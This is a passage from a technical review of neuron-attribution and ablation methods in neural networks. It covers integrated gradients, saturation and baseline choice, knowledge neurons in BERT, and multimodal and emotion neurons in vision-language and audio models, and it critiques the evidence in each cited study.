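With the concept present, $h_1 + h_2$ is 2, which is above the point where the output stops rising, so a small change to either neuron doesn't change the output and the gradient is 0. On the path from zero, both neurons increase together, and the output rises until each reaches ½ and then stays flat. The gradient with respect to $h_1$ is therefore 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, which averages 0.5. With the concept absent, both neurons are 0 and the gradient is 1.

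Each attribution patching score here equals the result of exact patching in the same direction. The integrated gradients score of 0.5 for $h_1$ equals the neuron's Shapley value, but no single ablation or patch of $h_1$ has an effect of 0.5. The two neurons' scores of 0.5 add up to the effect of ablating both.

The other two small networks show what integrated gradients can miss. All the activations and differences are 1, so the scores equal the slopes:

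| Output | Gradient, concept present | Gradient, concept absent | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, h_1 + h_2)$: either neuron is enough | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $(h_1 + h_2)/2$: each neuron adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $\max(0, h_1 + h_2 - 1)$: both are needed | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients gives the same score in all three networks, although they respond differently to ablating $h_1$. Comparing the gradients from the two runs distinguishes the networks and requires only one extra backward pass. Integrated gradients is complete and also linear (its scores for the sum of two functions are the sums of its scores for each). Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that any method with both properties can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to local changes, a more general result cited in *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues,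 2026).

### Saturation and the choice of baseline

The zero gradient in the first network is an example of saturation, where small changes to an input don't affect the output, even though the output depends on that input. Probabilities saturate too. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives the right one a probability $p$ of 99.9%. The slope of the probability with respect to the logit difference is $p(1-p)$, or about 0.001. If a neuron adds 5 to the logit difference, gradient times activation estimates its effect as 0.5 percentage points. Zeroing the neuron lowers the probability to 87.1%, a drop of 12.8 points. Using the logit difference as the output avoids this error, but saturation inside the network remains.

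Gradients can also overestimate the effect of removing a neuron. In the compensation example, the output is $h_1 + \text{ReLU}(c - h_1)$, where $c$ is 1 when the concept is present. If $h_1$ is 1.2, the backup neuron is off and doesn't respond to small changes, so gradient times activation gives 1.2. Zeroing $h_1$ switches the backup on, and the output falls only from 1.2 to 1. A gradient includes the effects of later neurons that respond to small changes, such as the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues measured, but not those of backups that need a larger change to become active.

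The score also depends on the baseline, much as an ablation depends on its replacement value. Suppose the output rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation of the neuron that averages 6 on pictures with dogs and 2 on pictures without. On a typical dog picture, the neuron scores 3 with a baseline of zero, 1 with its average of 4 as the baseline, and 2 with the counterfactual value of 2. A second neuron with the same effect per unit, but an activation that is always 5, would score 2.5 with a baseline of zero and 0 with the counterfactual value. A baseline of zero would therefore rank it above many neurons that do respond to dogs.

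### Knowledge neurons in BERT

The best-known use of integrated gradients on single neurons is an attempt to find where a language model stores facts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, gave BERT prompts with a missing word, such as "The capital of Ireland is __". They scored its feed-forward neurons at the position of the blank by

$$\text{Attr}_i = \bar{h}_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{h}_i)}{\partial h_i}\,d\alpha$$

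where $\bar{h}_i$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P(a)$ is the probability of the right answer when the neuron is held at $a$. They approximated the integral with 20 steps.

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons whose scores were at least about a fifth of the highest. To filter out neurons related to wording, they then kept only those shared by most paraphrases of the same fact. They adjusted the threshold for sharing until the average number of neurons per fact lay between 2 and 5, so the final average of 4.13 isn't evidence that BERT stores facts in so few neurons. The overlap between facts is more informative, since two facts about different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared only 0.09 neurons on average.

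Dai and colleagues then tested the neurons on 27,738 facts. Setting the activations of a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 29.03%, and doubling them raised it by 31.17%. These are relative changes, so an average suppression would lower a probability of 60% to about 43%. As a control, they chose neurons in the same way but scored them by activation alone. Suppressing those neurons lowered the probability by only 1.47%, and amplifying them lowered it by 1.27%.

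The comparison is good evidence that the scores find neurons that affect the answer, and that large activations are a poor guide to which neurons do. But the suppression test may be close to circular. In the formula as written, only one neuron's activation changes while the rest of the network runs as usual, so the integral equals $P(\bar{h}_i) - P(0)$, the drop caused by zeroing the neuron. If Dai and colleagues computed the score this way, they selected neurons by the same effect that the suppression test measures.

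They probably didn't compute the score quite this way. Scaling BERT's 36,864 neurons one at a time, in 20 steps for each of nine prompts, would take 6.6 million gradient computations per fact, but they report an average of 13.3 seconds per fact. They presumably scaled many neurons together, which would make the score ordinary integrated gradients and the suppression test more independent of it.

To change a fact, Dai and colleagues altered the output weights of about four neurons, subtracting the vector for the old answer and adding eight times the vector for the new one. The new answer became BERT's first choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they altered random neurons. This is weak evidence that the neurons store the fact, because any neuron that is strongly active at the blank would promote the new word after this change, and random neurons are usually almost inactive. The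 neurons with the largest activations would have been a better control.

The second experiment tested specificity by setting neurons' output weights to zero. For each of four relations, it erased the 20 neurons that appeared most often among the relation's facts and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts the right word less well. For place of birth, perplexity rose by 106.6% on the erased relation and 1.1% on other relations. For country of citizenship, the rises were 36.7% and 4.2%. The neurons clearly matter more to their own relation than to others. However, BERT's perplexity on places of birth was 1,450 before the erasure, about as uncertain as a choice among 1,450 equally likely words, so it could predict few of these facts correctly even then.

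### Storing facts or promoting words

If the knowledge neuron method finds where a model stores facts, it should not find equally localised neurons for things that aren't facts. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied it to how BERT chooses between singular "this" or "that" and plural "these" or "those". One neuron in layer 9 appeared in the results for every plural pair of determiner and noun. Another, in layer 10, appeared for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of those with "that". The neurons for grammar were as localised as those for facts and lay in the same upper layers.

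Suppressing the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words that Niu and colleagues had not used when identifying it, including "both" and "several". But it also significantly lowered the probability of "scattered", which is more common with plural nouns but also grammatical with singular ones, as in "scattered rioting". The neuron therefore seems to track which words tend to occur together, and grammatical number is only part of that.

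Suppressing the number neurons rarely changed which form BERT chose. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%. Niu and colleagues also cite tests by Yao and colleagues, in which the method for editing facts produced the intended new answer 1.66% to 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Niu and colleagues conclude that these neurons hold patterns of word use and that the rest of the network determines the final choice.

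The small change in correct choices is good evidence against a single "plural store", but weaker evidence that the neurons play little part in the choice, because other neurons may carry the same information. Niu and colleagues also used zero as the replacement value, and in Han and colleagues' experiment zero lowered accuracy much less than counterfactual values did.

Their argument about knowledge also depends on a demanding definition of it. They used a different method, which edits feed-forward weights, to change a model's answer for the capital of Canada to Rome, but the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". They take such failures to show that the edit didn't change the model's knowledge, but the failures could equally show that a model stores each direction of a relation separately. The results on "scattered" are more damaging to the claim that a neuron stores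 a fact, because they concern why the neuron affects the model's output.

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) used the method of Dai and colleagues to rank neurons in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small on 20 factual prompts, then zeroed the top 20 neurons for each prompt. The probability of the right answer rose by 8.0 percentage points on average, though it should have fallen if these neurons had supplied the fact. It rose by 0.3 to 24.3 points for 17 prompts, hardly changed for two and fell by 2.1 points for one.

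Eight neurons were each in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, although the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter". In another test, Balogh copied the activations of the top 20 neurons from a prompt about one country's capital into a prompt about another's. This transferred none of the five facts tested and changed the probability of the copied fact by less than 0.02 points. He concludes that the neurons route information that attention has already supplied, rather than store it.

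The direction of the first result is unlikely to be chance, since only one of 20 prompts showed a clear fall. The tests are good evidence that these groups of neurons don't supply the answers to these prompts, but poor evidence that they perform routing, which would require them to control whether other signals reach the output. Balogh found that many of them promote common words such as "the" and "and". Zeroing such neurons would raise the probability of "Paris" even if they had no control over other signals. He also describes the routing scheme as diagnostic rather than causal, since zeroing the neuron that best indicates which route is active changed the model's perplexity by less than 0.1%.

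The rise in probability is odd because a large positive score should mark a neuron that raises the probability of the answer, so zeroing several such neurons should lower it. Ranking by absolute score would explain the rise, because it would also select neurons that lower the probability. Strong interactions among the 20 neurons could explain it too. Measuring the effect of zeroing each neuron separately would distinguish these explanations.

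The results also provide little evidence about the original neurons in BERT. Filtering across paraphrases cut the original sets to about four neurons, but Balogh describes no such filtering. He tested the method only on the last layer of GPT-2, and earlier layers could supply facts that the last layer adjusts. BERT also reads the words on both sides of a blank, whereas GPT-2 reads only the preceding words. Balogh leaves open whether the neurons in BERT store facts.

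### Agreement with exhaustive interventions

To measure how well gradient scores predict the effects of interventions, a researcher needs a network small enough to test every component. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) used a model of the fruit fly's motion vision with 604 adjustable connections, each linking one cell type to another. It intervened on every connection in ten trained copies of the model, replacing the connection's signal with zero, its average over other films, or its value on a counterfactual film, and measured two behaviours in each copy. It then compared the effects with scores from integrated gradients and from a first-order method that, like attribution patching, uses the gradient from a single run.

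The table gives the average rank correlation between scores and effects:

| Replacement assumed by the score | Replacement used in the intervention | First-order | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Zero | Average | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Average | Average | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Zero | Counterfactual | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Counterfactual | Counterfactual | 0.79 | 0.38 |

For average replacement, matching the score to the intervention raised the first-order correlation from 0.126 to 0.872. A matched score multiplies the gradient by the difference between the connection's signal and its replacement, as in the first formula of this section. Choosing the right baseline can therefore make the score much more accurate with almost no extra computation.

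The simpler method did better here than integrated gradients, probably because the comparison was with interventions on one connection at a time. Integrated gradients changed all 604 connections together and divided their joint effect among them, as it did with the two neurons that each scored 0.5. A gradient from the intact network better predicts the effect of changing one connection alone, provided the response is nearly linear.

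The most important connections were easier to find than the full correlations suggest. Even with the wrong baseline, a connection with one of the 20 largest effects scored higher than another connection more than 91% of the time. But the 20 highest-scoring connections included only 44% to 66% of the 20 with the largest effects.

Dhawan's results concern connections in a small recurrent network with a fixed wiring plan, so the correlations may be quite different for neurons in a language model. Scores that agree with the effects of single interventions also don't identify a group of connections that works together. When Dhawan ranked the connections by their measured effects, he had to keep a median of 320 of the 604 to reproduce the behaviour with the others set to zero. When he ranked them by first-order scores, he needed all 604.

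### Learning scores for groups

Arora and colleagues address this problem by training the scores. At each training step, their method picks a random number $k$ and uses the current scores $S_i$ to give each component a weight,

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_i + c_k)}}$$

where they choose $c_k$ so that the weights add up to $k$. A component with a weight near 1 keeps its normal activation, while one with a weight near 0 takes its value from a counterfactual input. Training then adjusts the scores so that the model still gives the original answer. Because $k$ varies, the result is one ranking whose top 10, top 100 and top 1,000 components should all preserve as much of the behaviour as possible.

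The first step of this training gives attribution patching scores, calculated in the partly patched model. Averaging these scores over $k$ gives a weighted form of integrated gradients. Later steps can account for interactions that a single calculation misses.

The method averaged 5.6 on a public benchmark for finding circuits, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. It also outperformed all the baselines that Arora and colleagues tested, including gradient times activation difference, integrated gradients and patching one component at a time.

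The score of 5.6 is far above the score of about 1 that a circuit would get if it always matched the intact model. The benchmark uses the same ratio as Hanna and colleagues' $F$, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so the high score means that the circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the whole model does. This can happen if a circuit leaves out components that oppose the answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio has no upper limit, so they added a measure based on how often small circuits still prefer the right answer. On this measure, which they also applied to single feed-forward neurons, their method either beat integrated gradients or came close behind, depending on the kind of component.

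They also found that their learned rankings mostly matched those of the weaker gradient methods for attention heads but differed for feed-forward layers. Patching one component at a time gave rankings closer to the learned ones. The comparison used whole layers rather than individual neurons, but it suggests that gradient scores need the most checking in the feed-forward layers, which contain the neurons.

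### Neurons that respond to a concept's absence

Gradient methods can also score the pixels of an image by their effect on a neuron, to find out what activates it. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) points out that this approach overlooks neurons that respond when a concept is absent. By the paper's definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. For example, a neuron might help identify an Irish setter by responding to setter features and being inhibited by spaniel features. A picture of a setter has no spaniel pixels to score, so the result shows only the setter features.

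To fix this, they compute the same neuron's scores on pictures of other classes. A picture of a spaniel contains the inhibiting features, which get negative scores. They also search for the image patches that activate each neuron least, whereas standard methods usually look only at those that activate it most.

To test the least activating patches, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most activated each unit in the last layer of the network VGG19 and inserted a patch into a corner of each. The average activation fell from 2.98 to 0.94 with these patches, but only to 2.68 with random ones. Two other networks showed the same pattern. Some drop is expected because the patches were chosen for their low activations, but the test shows that they also suppress a neuron when other parts of the image activate it.

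Such neurons also cause a problem when researchers measure a neuron's effect on the output against a baseline of zero. On a picture of a spaniel, the setter neuron's activation may be 0. Gradient times activation is then 0, and zeroing the neuron changes nothing, even though its inactivity helps prevent the network from classifying the picture as a setter. Attribution patching can detect this effect because it uses the neuron's activation on a matched picture without the spaniel features, which is above 0, as the baseline.

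Hesse and colleagues also showed that missing these effects can matter in practice. They trained a network on pictures of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant one did. They then applied a common remedy, which penalises the network for relying on the patch when it predicts "benign". The network still correctly identified only 17% of malignant lesions with a patch, apparently because it had learned to use the patch's absence as a sign of malignancy. When they also penalised negative scores for "malignant", the figure rose to 43%.

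### Screening with gradients before ablation

A screen only has to put most of the important neurons on a list short enough to test. In Dhawan's experiment, the 40 connections with the highest matched first-order scores contained 82% of the 20 with the largest effects. Testing only those 40 would have taken 40 interventions instead of 604. Choosing the 40 by integrated gradients would have found 68% of the same 20.

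The researcher should use her planned replacement value as the baseline. She should also take gradients from both runs, because one gradient may be zero when neurons are redundant. Finally, she should test a random sample of the neurons that the screen rejected. If she tests 400 rejected neurons in GPT-2 small and finds no large effects, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.75% of the rejected neurons have one. That could still be more than 200 neurons, so this check doesn't show that the screen found every neuron with a large effect.

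Interventions can also be made faster without gradients. In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) zero each neuron while the model processes one vector that averages many examples of a concept, such as 2,000 hateful comments. This takes one test per neuron instead of a separate test for each example. But they take the vector from the model's last layer and feed it in at the first, where such inputs don't normally occur. They also send each layer's output directly to the final prediction, so the score leaves out how later layers would respond. The method is therefore also a way to pick out candidate neurons, which should then be tested with ordinary ablation.

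A gradient score alone can't establish that a neuron is necessary or sufficient, because both claims are about changes in activation that may be too large for the gradient to predict. A score near zero is poor evidence that the network doesn't use a neuron, since saturation or an unsuitable baseline can produce it. Neither a high score nor a deficit after ablation identifies the neuron's concept. On the prompt "The capital of Ireland is", a neuron that promotes "Dublin" after questions about Ireland could get the same score as one that promotes any capital city or one that promotes any proper noun. Only interventions on other prompts would tell them apart.

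## Neurons that respond to a concept in both images and text

A vision-language model can receive a dog as a photograph or as the word "dog". A neuron that responds to both seems a better candidate for a "dog" neuron than one that responds only to photographs, because neither fur nor spelling can explain both responses. But the model often has to give the same answer in both cases and uses the same later layers to produce it, so a neuron can affect the answer in both cases without representing dogs.

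### Where images and text meet

In the most common design, described in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2023), an image encoder supplies input to a language model. The encoder cuts the picture into patches and produces a vector for each. A projection layer converts these vectors to the length the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the patches and the words of the prompt as one sequence and writes an answer token by token.

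A feed-forward neuron in the language model applies the same weights at every position in this sequence, so it can respond both to parts of the picture and to words. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model of this kind, has 32 feed-forward layers with 11,008 neurons each, or 352,256 in total. Neurons in the image encoder and the projection layer receive only the picture, so they can respond to the word "dog" only if the word appears in the picture, for example on a sign.

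The position at which a neuron responds also matters. A neuron that is active at the image patches that show a dog and at the word "dog" in a sentence may detect dogs. If it is active only at the last position, where the model predicts the next word, it may respond in both modalities because the model is about to output "dog".

CLIP, an earlier model from OpenAI, joins images and text differently. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and training brings the output vectors of matching images and captions close together. For an image $I$ and a text $t$, the model computes

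$$\text{sim}(I,t) = \frac{M_{\text{image}}(I)\cdot M_{\text{text}}(t)}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert\,\lVert M_{\text{text}}(t)\rVert}$$

To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with texts such as "A photo of a dog" and picks the closest match. Its image and text encoders are connected only through this comparison, so no neuron in either encoder receives both a photograph and typed text.

### The first multimodal neurons

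In 2021 Goh and colleagues reported that some neurons in CLIP's image encoder responded to the same person or symbol in photographs, in drawings and as a written name. The encoder received the name as pixels, but the finding is still remarkable because a photograph of someone and the letters of their name have almost no visual features in common. However, this selectivity doesn't show what CLIP does with the activations.

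Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied what a neuron contributes to the image encoder's output. The part that goes straight to the output is close to constant from one image to the next, so it reveals little. They measured instead what later attention heads pick up from the neuron and carry to the output, which they call its second-order effect:

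$$\phi_i(I) = \sum_{\text{later heads } q}\;\sum_{j} a_{q,j}(I)\,h_{i,j}(I)\; P\,W_q\,v_i$$

Here $h_{i,j}$ is the neuron's activation at position $j$, $a_{q,j}$ is the attention weight that head $q$ gives to that position, $v_i$ contains the neuron's output weights, $W_q$ is the matrix that the head applies to its input, and $P$ maps the result into the space shared by images and text.

In a 12-layer CLIP model, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the second-order effects of all the layer 9 neurons with their averages, and ImageNet accuracy fell to 29.6%. When they replaced the activations themselves and let the later layers run as usual, accuracy fell only to 52.3%. They attribute the difference to self-repair, but it could also arise because later feed-forward layers normally oppose these neurons, like the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found in language models. Either way, the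 29.6% figure measures what the neurons send through attention, and the 52.3% figure better indicates how much CLIP's accuracy depends on them.

Each neuron's second-order effect was large for fewer than 2% of images and lay mostly along one direction. Because texts have vectors in the same space, Gandelsman and colleagues could describe that direction as a combination of phrases. The phrases for one neuron often had little to do with each other. For neuron 2914, they included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a Bullmastiff dog. Neither "car" nor "dog" is a good description of a neuron that contributes to CLIP's vectors for both, even if the neuron looks selective on a narrow set of pictures.

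In 2023 Schwettmann and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to a concept in both images and text in a transformer trained only on text. After attaching an image encoder, they used gradients to find feed-forward neurons that turned image input into related words. The transformer's text training presumably gave these neurons output weights that promoted those words before it received any images. The result shows that images can activate neurons the model uses to produce words, but not that those neurons represent what the images contain.

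Pan and colleagues found multimodal neurons in LLaVA and another vision-language model, InstructBLIP, without gradients. While the model described a photograph, they scored each neuron for each noun $t$ in the description by

$$s_i(t) = h_i\,(v_i \cdot u_t)$$

where $h_i$ is the neuron's activation at the last position and $u_t$ is the vector that the model uses to score the word $t$ as its next output. The score is the amount that the neuron adds directly to the word's score, if one ignores the model's final rescaling. The highest-scoring neurons were mostly in the later layers. They meet the definition of a neuron that promotes an answer word, and nothing in the selection requires them to respond to "dog" in a text.

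Their test of specificity doesn't add much. It compares a neuron's average score for related words with its average score for random words, but it defines related words as those the neuron already promotes most, so these words should score higher for almost any neuron.

Pan and colleagues also edited the neurons to make the model replace one word with another in its captions. They changed the output weights from $v_i$ to $v_i'$ by reducing

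$$h_i\,(v_i' \cdot u_{\text{old}} - v_i' \cdot u_{\text{new}}) + \beta\,\lVert v_i' - v_i\rVert$$

The first part makes the neuron promote the new word more than the old one, and the second keeps the change small. As with the edits to BERT's knowledge neurons, editing any strongly active neuron this way could change the output. Perturbing these neurons also reportedly changed captions significantly and sometimes produced gibberish, which should not happen if a neuron stood only for dogs.

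### Predicted deficits for a dog and a car

If ablating a neuron makes a model worse at both naming dogs in photographs and answering "dog" to questions about a text, the neuron could be any of several kinds. To distinguish them, a researcher needs to test a second concept and ask a question whose answer doesn't name the concept.

She could show the model a photograph of a dog or give it the sentence "A dog was waiting outside the shop." For each, she asks what it is and then whether it could bark. For a car, she asks what it is and then whether it has an engine. The first word in each table cell is the predicted result for naming, and the second is the predicted result for the yes-or-no question.

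| Ablated neuron | Dog, photo | Dog, text | Car, photo | Car, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Represents dogs in either modality | Worse / worse | Worse / worse | Same / same | Same / same |
| Responds to a visual feature, such as fur | Worse / worse | Same / same | Same / same | Same / same |
| Responds to the written word "dog" | Same / same | Worse / worse | Same / same | Same / same |
| Promotes the answer "dog" | Worse / same | Worse / same | Same / same | Same / same |
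| General-purpose | Worse / worse | Worse / worse | Worse / worse | Worse / worse |

Intervening on any of three of these neurons makes the model worse at naming a dog from both images and text, but only one of the three represents dogs. The yes-or-no questions show which neuron merely promotes the answer, and the test with the car shows which one is general-purpose.

These predictions depend on careful wording of the questions. If the question about the photograph is "Is there a dog here?", ablating a word-reading neuron would impair the answer because the question contains the word "dog". A photograph of a kennel with "DOG" painted on it would cause the same problem. The model must also answer the yes-or-no questions immediately. If it first writes "This is a dog, and dogs bark", a neuron that only promotes the word "dog" could affect the answer.

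Two concepts are also too few. A neuron for animals in general would give the same results as the dog neuron until someone tested a cat. Intervening on neuron 2914 in CLIP, if it affected the answers at all, might impair those about both dogs and cars, so the neuron would look general-purpose until someone tested a teapot. A neuron could even match the top row by responding to fur in photographs and, for an unrelated reason, to the word "dog" in text. The researcher could check for this by testing fur coats and hairless dogs.

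Redundancy could also leave every cell at "same". Patching across modalities would help in that case. The researcher copies the neuron's activation from a run on a photograph of a dog into a run on a sentence about a cat, at the last position in both, and asks the model whether the animal could bark. If the neuron represents dogs in either modality and is sufficient to affect the answer, the model's answer should shift towards "yes". A neuron that only promotes the word "dog" should not cause this shift.

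### Removing neurons that every answer needs

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (*Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, 2026) compared vision-language models with text-only models that specialise in mathematics or reasoning. They gave the text-only models written arithmetic problems and the vision-language models geometry problems with diagrams. They counted a neuron as active if removing it changed its layer's output by more than a threshold. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, have matching language-model layers. Of the 6,312 neurons active in at least one of these two models, 4,703 were active in both.

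They then removed the shared neurons from three vision-language models. As a control, they removed the same number of random neurons from the same layers and the same kinds of weight matrix. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B were:

| Test | Intact | Shared neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with pictures (MathVista) | 48.8 | 0.0 | 36.4 |
| Answer format on the same test | 68.8 | 0.0 | 47.2 |
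| Yes-or-no questions about photographs (POPE) | 86.2 | 0.0 | 75.9 |
| Multiple-choice science questions (ScienceQA) | 54.5 | 0.0 | 45.6 |

The other two models also scored 0.0 on every test. Cui and colleagues conclude that the shared neurons are both necessary for reasoning and specific to it. The evidence for necessity is very strong, but the zeros count against specificity. A model that had lost only its ability to reason could still get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. A score of 0.0 on those questions, and on answer format, suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, which is the result expected for general-purpose neurons (see the table).

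The selection method makes such a result likely. It selected only neurons that changed their layer's output for every problem in the sample. A neuron that responds only to triangles would be excluded if any problem lacked a triangle, so the method excludes the neurons most likely to represent a narrow concept. It also favours neurons with large effects, while the random controls mostly have small ones. Better controls would be neurons with equally large effects on text that requires no reasoning. The neurons active only in the vision-language model would also be a useful comparison.

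"Shared" also has a different meaning here, referring to neurons that two models use, whether or not each neuron responds to both pictures and text. The input to the vision-language model included the diagram, the written problem and the model's own written solution, so a neuron that responded only to mathematical writing could count as shared. Most of the shared neurons were also rows or columns of the matrices that produce attention keys, which help determine how much weight attention heads give each token, so they aren't feed-forward neurons.

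Cui and colleagues tried to identify what the neurons do by amplifying them and counting the words the model produced. One neuron favoured "cube", "square" and "round". By this measure, 80.4% of the neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B were related to mathematics. But the prompts were mathematical problems, and the count includes words the model would have produced without the amplification. Even a correct count would show only which words a neuron promotes, which fits both the first and fourth rows of the table.

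Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, looked for neurons whose loss disables the whole model. They ranked the neurons in LLaVA-1.5-7B by the size of their activations while the model described photographs of ten kinds of object, then zeroed them in order, starting with the largest. Zeroing five feed-forward neurons, three in layer 1 and two in layer 30, was enough to make the model output only the token that marks the end of an answer.

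Lu and colleagues' results fill in more of the table than those of Cui and colleagues. Ablating the same five neurons disabled the model for all ten kinds of object. Its perplexity rose from 2.20 to 8,820 on photographs of dogs and from 2.26 to 8,560 on photographs of cars. The model also collapsed when the input was only text. Since the damage extended across objects and to text, these are clearly general-purpose neurons, and Lu and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Disabling InstructBLIP took at least 1,200 ablations, so not every vision-language model depends this heavily on so few neurons.

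Repeated ablations of random neurons had a negligible effect, so the five neurons are unusual, but the random neurons presumably had much smaller activations. For LLaVA, the ranking used activation size alone, which is likely to select the kind of outlier units that Hanna and colleagues suspected in the language localizer. Replacing the five activations with their averages instead of zero would show whether the model depends on the information they carry or only on their staying near their usual values.

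Neither experiment distinguishes the loss of a shared concept from general damage to the model. A model that produces no usable text fails every test in the table, which hides any concept-specific deficit. A researcher could instead weaken the neurons in small steps and look for a level at which the model does worse on dogs but not on cars.

A researcher would need to read the model's answers as well as score them, because damage to its writing and damage to its use of the picture can produce similar scores. Zeroing the first few neurons in LLaVA, before the model collapsed, lowered the measured match between its captions and photographs of cars from 31 to 21, while perplexity stayed stable. Lu and colleagues found that these captions already contained unintelligible tokens, so the lower score does not necessarily show a loss of vision. When they removed neurons from the image encoder instead,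 the match fell to a similar level and perplexity rose only a little.

### Neurons that several tasks share

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, avoided total collapse and used a wider range of tasks. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B the same 12,000 images with four kinds of instruction: answer a question, read the text in a marked box, write a caption, or say whether a given caption fits. Because every task used the same images, differences between tasks can't come from the images' subject matter.

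For each task, they first found the attention heads that mattered most by replacing each head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer. They then scored every feed-forward neuron by how much its direct contribution to the right answer fell when they disrupted those heads. This contribution is nearly the same quantity that Pan and colleagues used. Masking the top 1% of neurons for each task in LLaVA lowered performance by these percentages of the original score:

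| Neurons masked | Questions | Reading text | Captions | Matching captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% for the task | 27.30 | 19.00 | 19.80 | 7.43 |
| Random neurons | 0.85 | 1.62 | 2.30 | 0.06 |

Ranking neurons the same way but without the attention heads gave an average drop of 5.33%, compared with 18.38% for the full method and 1.21% for random neurons. The neurons ranked without attention heads are a stricter control than random neurons because they also promote the right answer directly. The comparison is good evidence that the full method finds neurons the tasks depend on.

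Wang and colleagues then grouped the selected neurons by how many tasks they were selected for. Intervening on neurons shared by two or more tasks generally did more damage than intervening on those used for only one, especially if one of the tasks was question answering. Wang and colleagues suggest that neurons for question answering act as a hub for the others.

The evidence for this hub is weaker than the evidence for the full sets. The random control above matches the size of the full 1%, but each smaller group needs a random control of its own size, and the main comparison is only between the groups. For each task, it also compares the *most damaging* of several possible pairs with the single group that belongs to that task alone, which favours the pairs even if sharing makes no difference.

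Question answering may also look like a hub because its answers take many forms. In one of the paper's examples, the image shows a cat on a shoe, the answer is "cat", and the caption is "A cat standing on top of a shoe on the floor." A neuron that promotes "cat" would help with both the answer and the caption. Other questions in the dataset have yes-or-no answers, and the model also answers yes or no when it judges whether a caption fits an image.

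A neuron's importance for describing a picture can depend on whether the picture contains words. When the images contained text, disabling a group that involved neurons for reading text damaged captions most. After Wang and colleagues removed the text, disabling the neurons shared by captioning and question answering did the most damage.

All four tasks involve an image, so a neuron that many of them share could still respond only to visual features. The groups also combine all subjects, with no separate result for dogs or cars. The experiment shows that some neurons matter for several image tasks, but not that they respond to a concept in both images and text. Wang and colleagues could test for this by replacing each image with a written description and retesting the same groups.

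### Emotion in voices and faces

The best evidence for neurons that represent a concept across modalities comes from *Emotion Across Speech and Faces* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It studies images and sound instead of images and text, but the logic of the table is the same. The study used three models that accept both images and sound (Gemma-4-12B-it, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B) and five categories: anger, fear, happiness, sadness and neutral.

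To find neurons for emotions such as anger in faces, one study recorded how often each feed-forward neuron in the language model had a positive activation for each emotion. It assigned each neuron to the emotion for which the neuron was active most often, and scored the neuron by how much more often it was active for that emotion than for the next highest. The study kept the top 0.5% of neurons for each emotion, then repeated the procedure with speech. It used separate examples to choose the neurons and to test them.

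They then tested the neurons in the *other* modality. For instance, they zeroed the neurons for anger in speech and measured how well the model recognised anger, fear and the rest in faces. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the five emotions:

| Model | Test | Same emotion | Other emotions | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Faces, with neurons from speech | −18.07 | +0.86 | −0.28 |
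| MiniCPM | Faces, with neurons from speech | −5.33 | −0.27 | +0.13 |
| Qwen | Faces, with neurons from speech | −7.20 | −0.73 | −1.07 |
| Gemma | Speech, with neurons from faces | −8.54 | +0.83 | −0.40 |
| MiniCPM | Speech, with neurons from faces | −4.14 | +0.73 | −0.46 |
| Qwen | Speech, with neurons from faces | −7.33 | +1.10 | +0.06 |

General damage can't produce this pattern, because the other emotions hardly changed. The other emotions are also a better control than the random neurons, which Zhao and colleagues drew from all layers, although the emotion neurons were more common in the middle and later ones. Comparing the effects of the fear neurons on anger and of the anger neurons on anger, for example, involves only neurons that passed the same selection procedure. Neither a purely visual feature nor a purely acoustic one can explain the pattern, because it appeared with both faces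 and speech.

Ablating neurons from the other modality did 52% to 78% as much damage as ablating neurons from the tested modality, depending on the model and the direction. Zhao and colleagues also multiplied the activations by 1.5 instead of zeroing them. Amplifying neurons from speech raised Gemma's accuracy on the matching emotion in faces by 6.93 points and lowered its accuracy on the other emotions by 1.35 points. The smaller effects on speech call for some caution because MiniCPM had little accuracy to lose. It recognised only 27.47% of emotions in speech before any ablation, and guessing among five options would give 20%.

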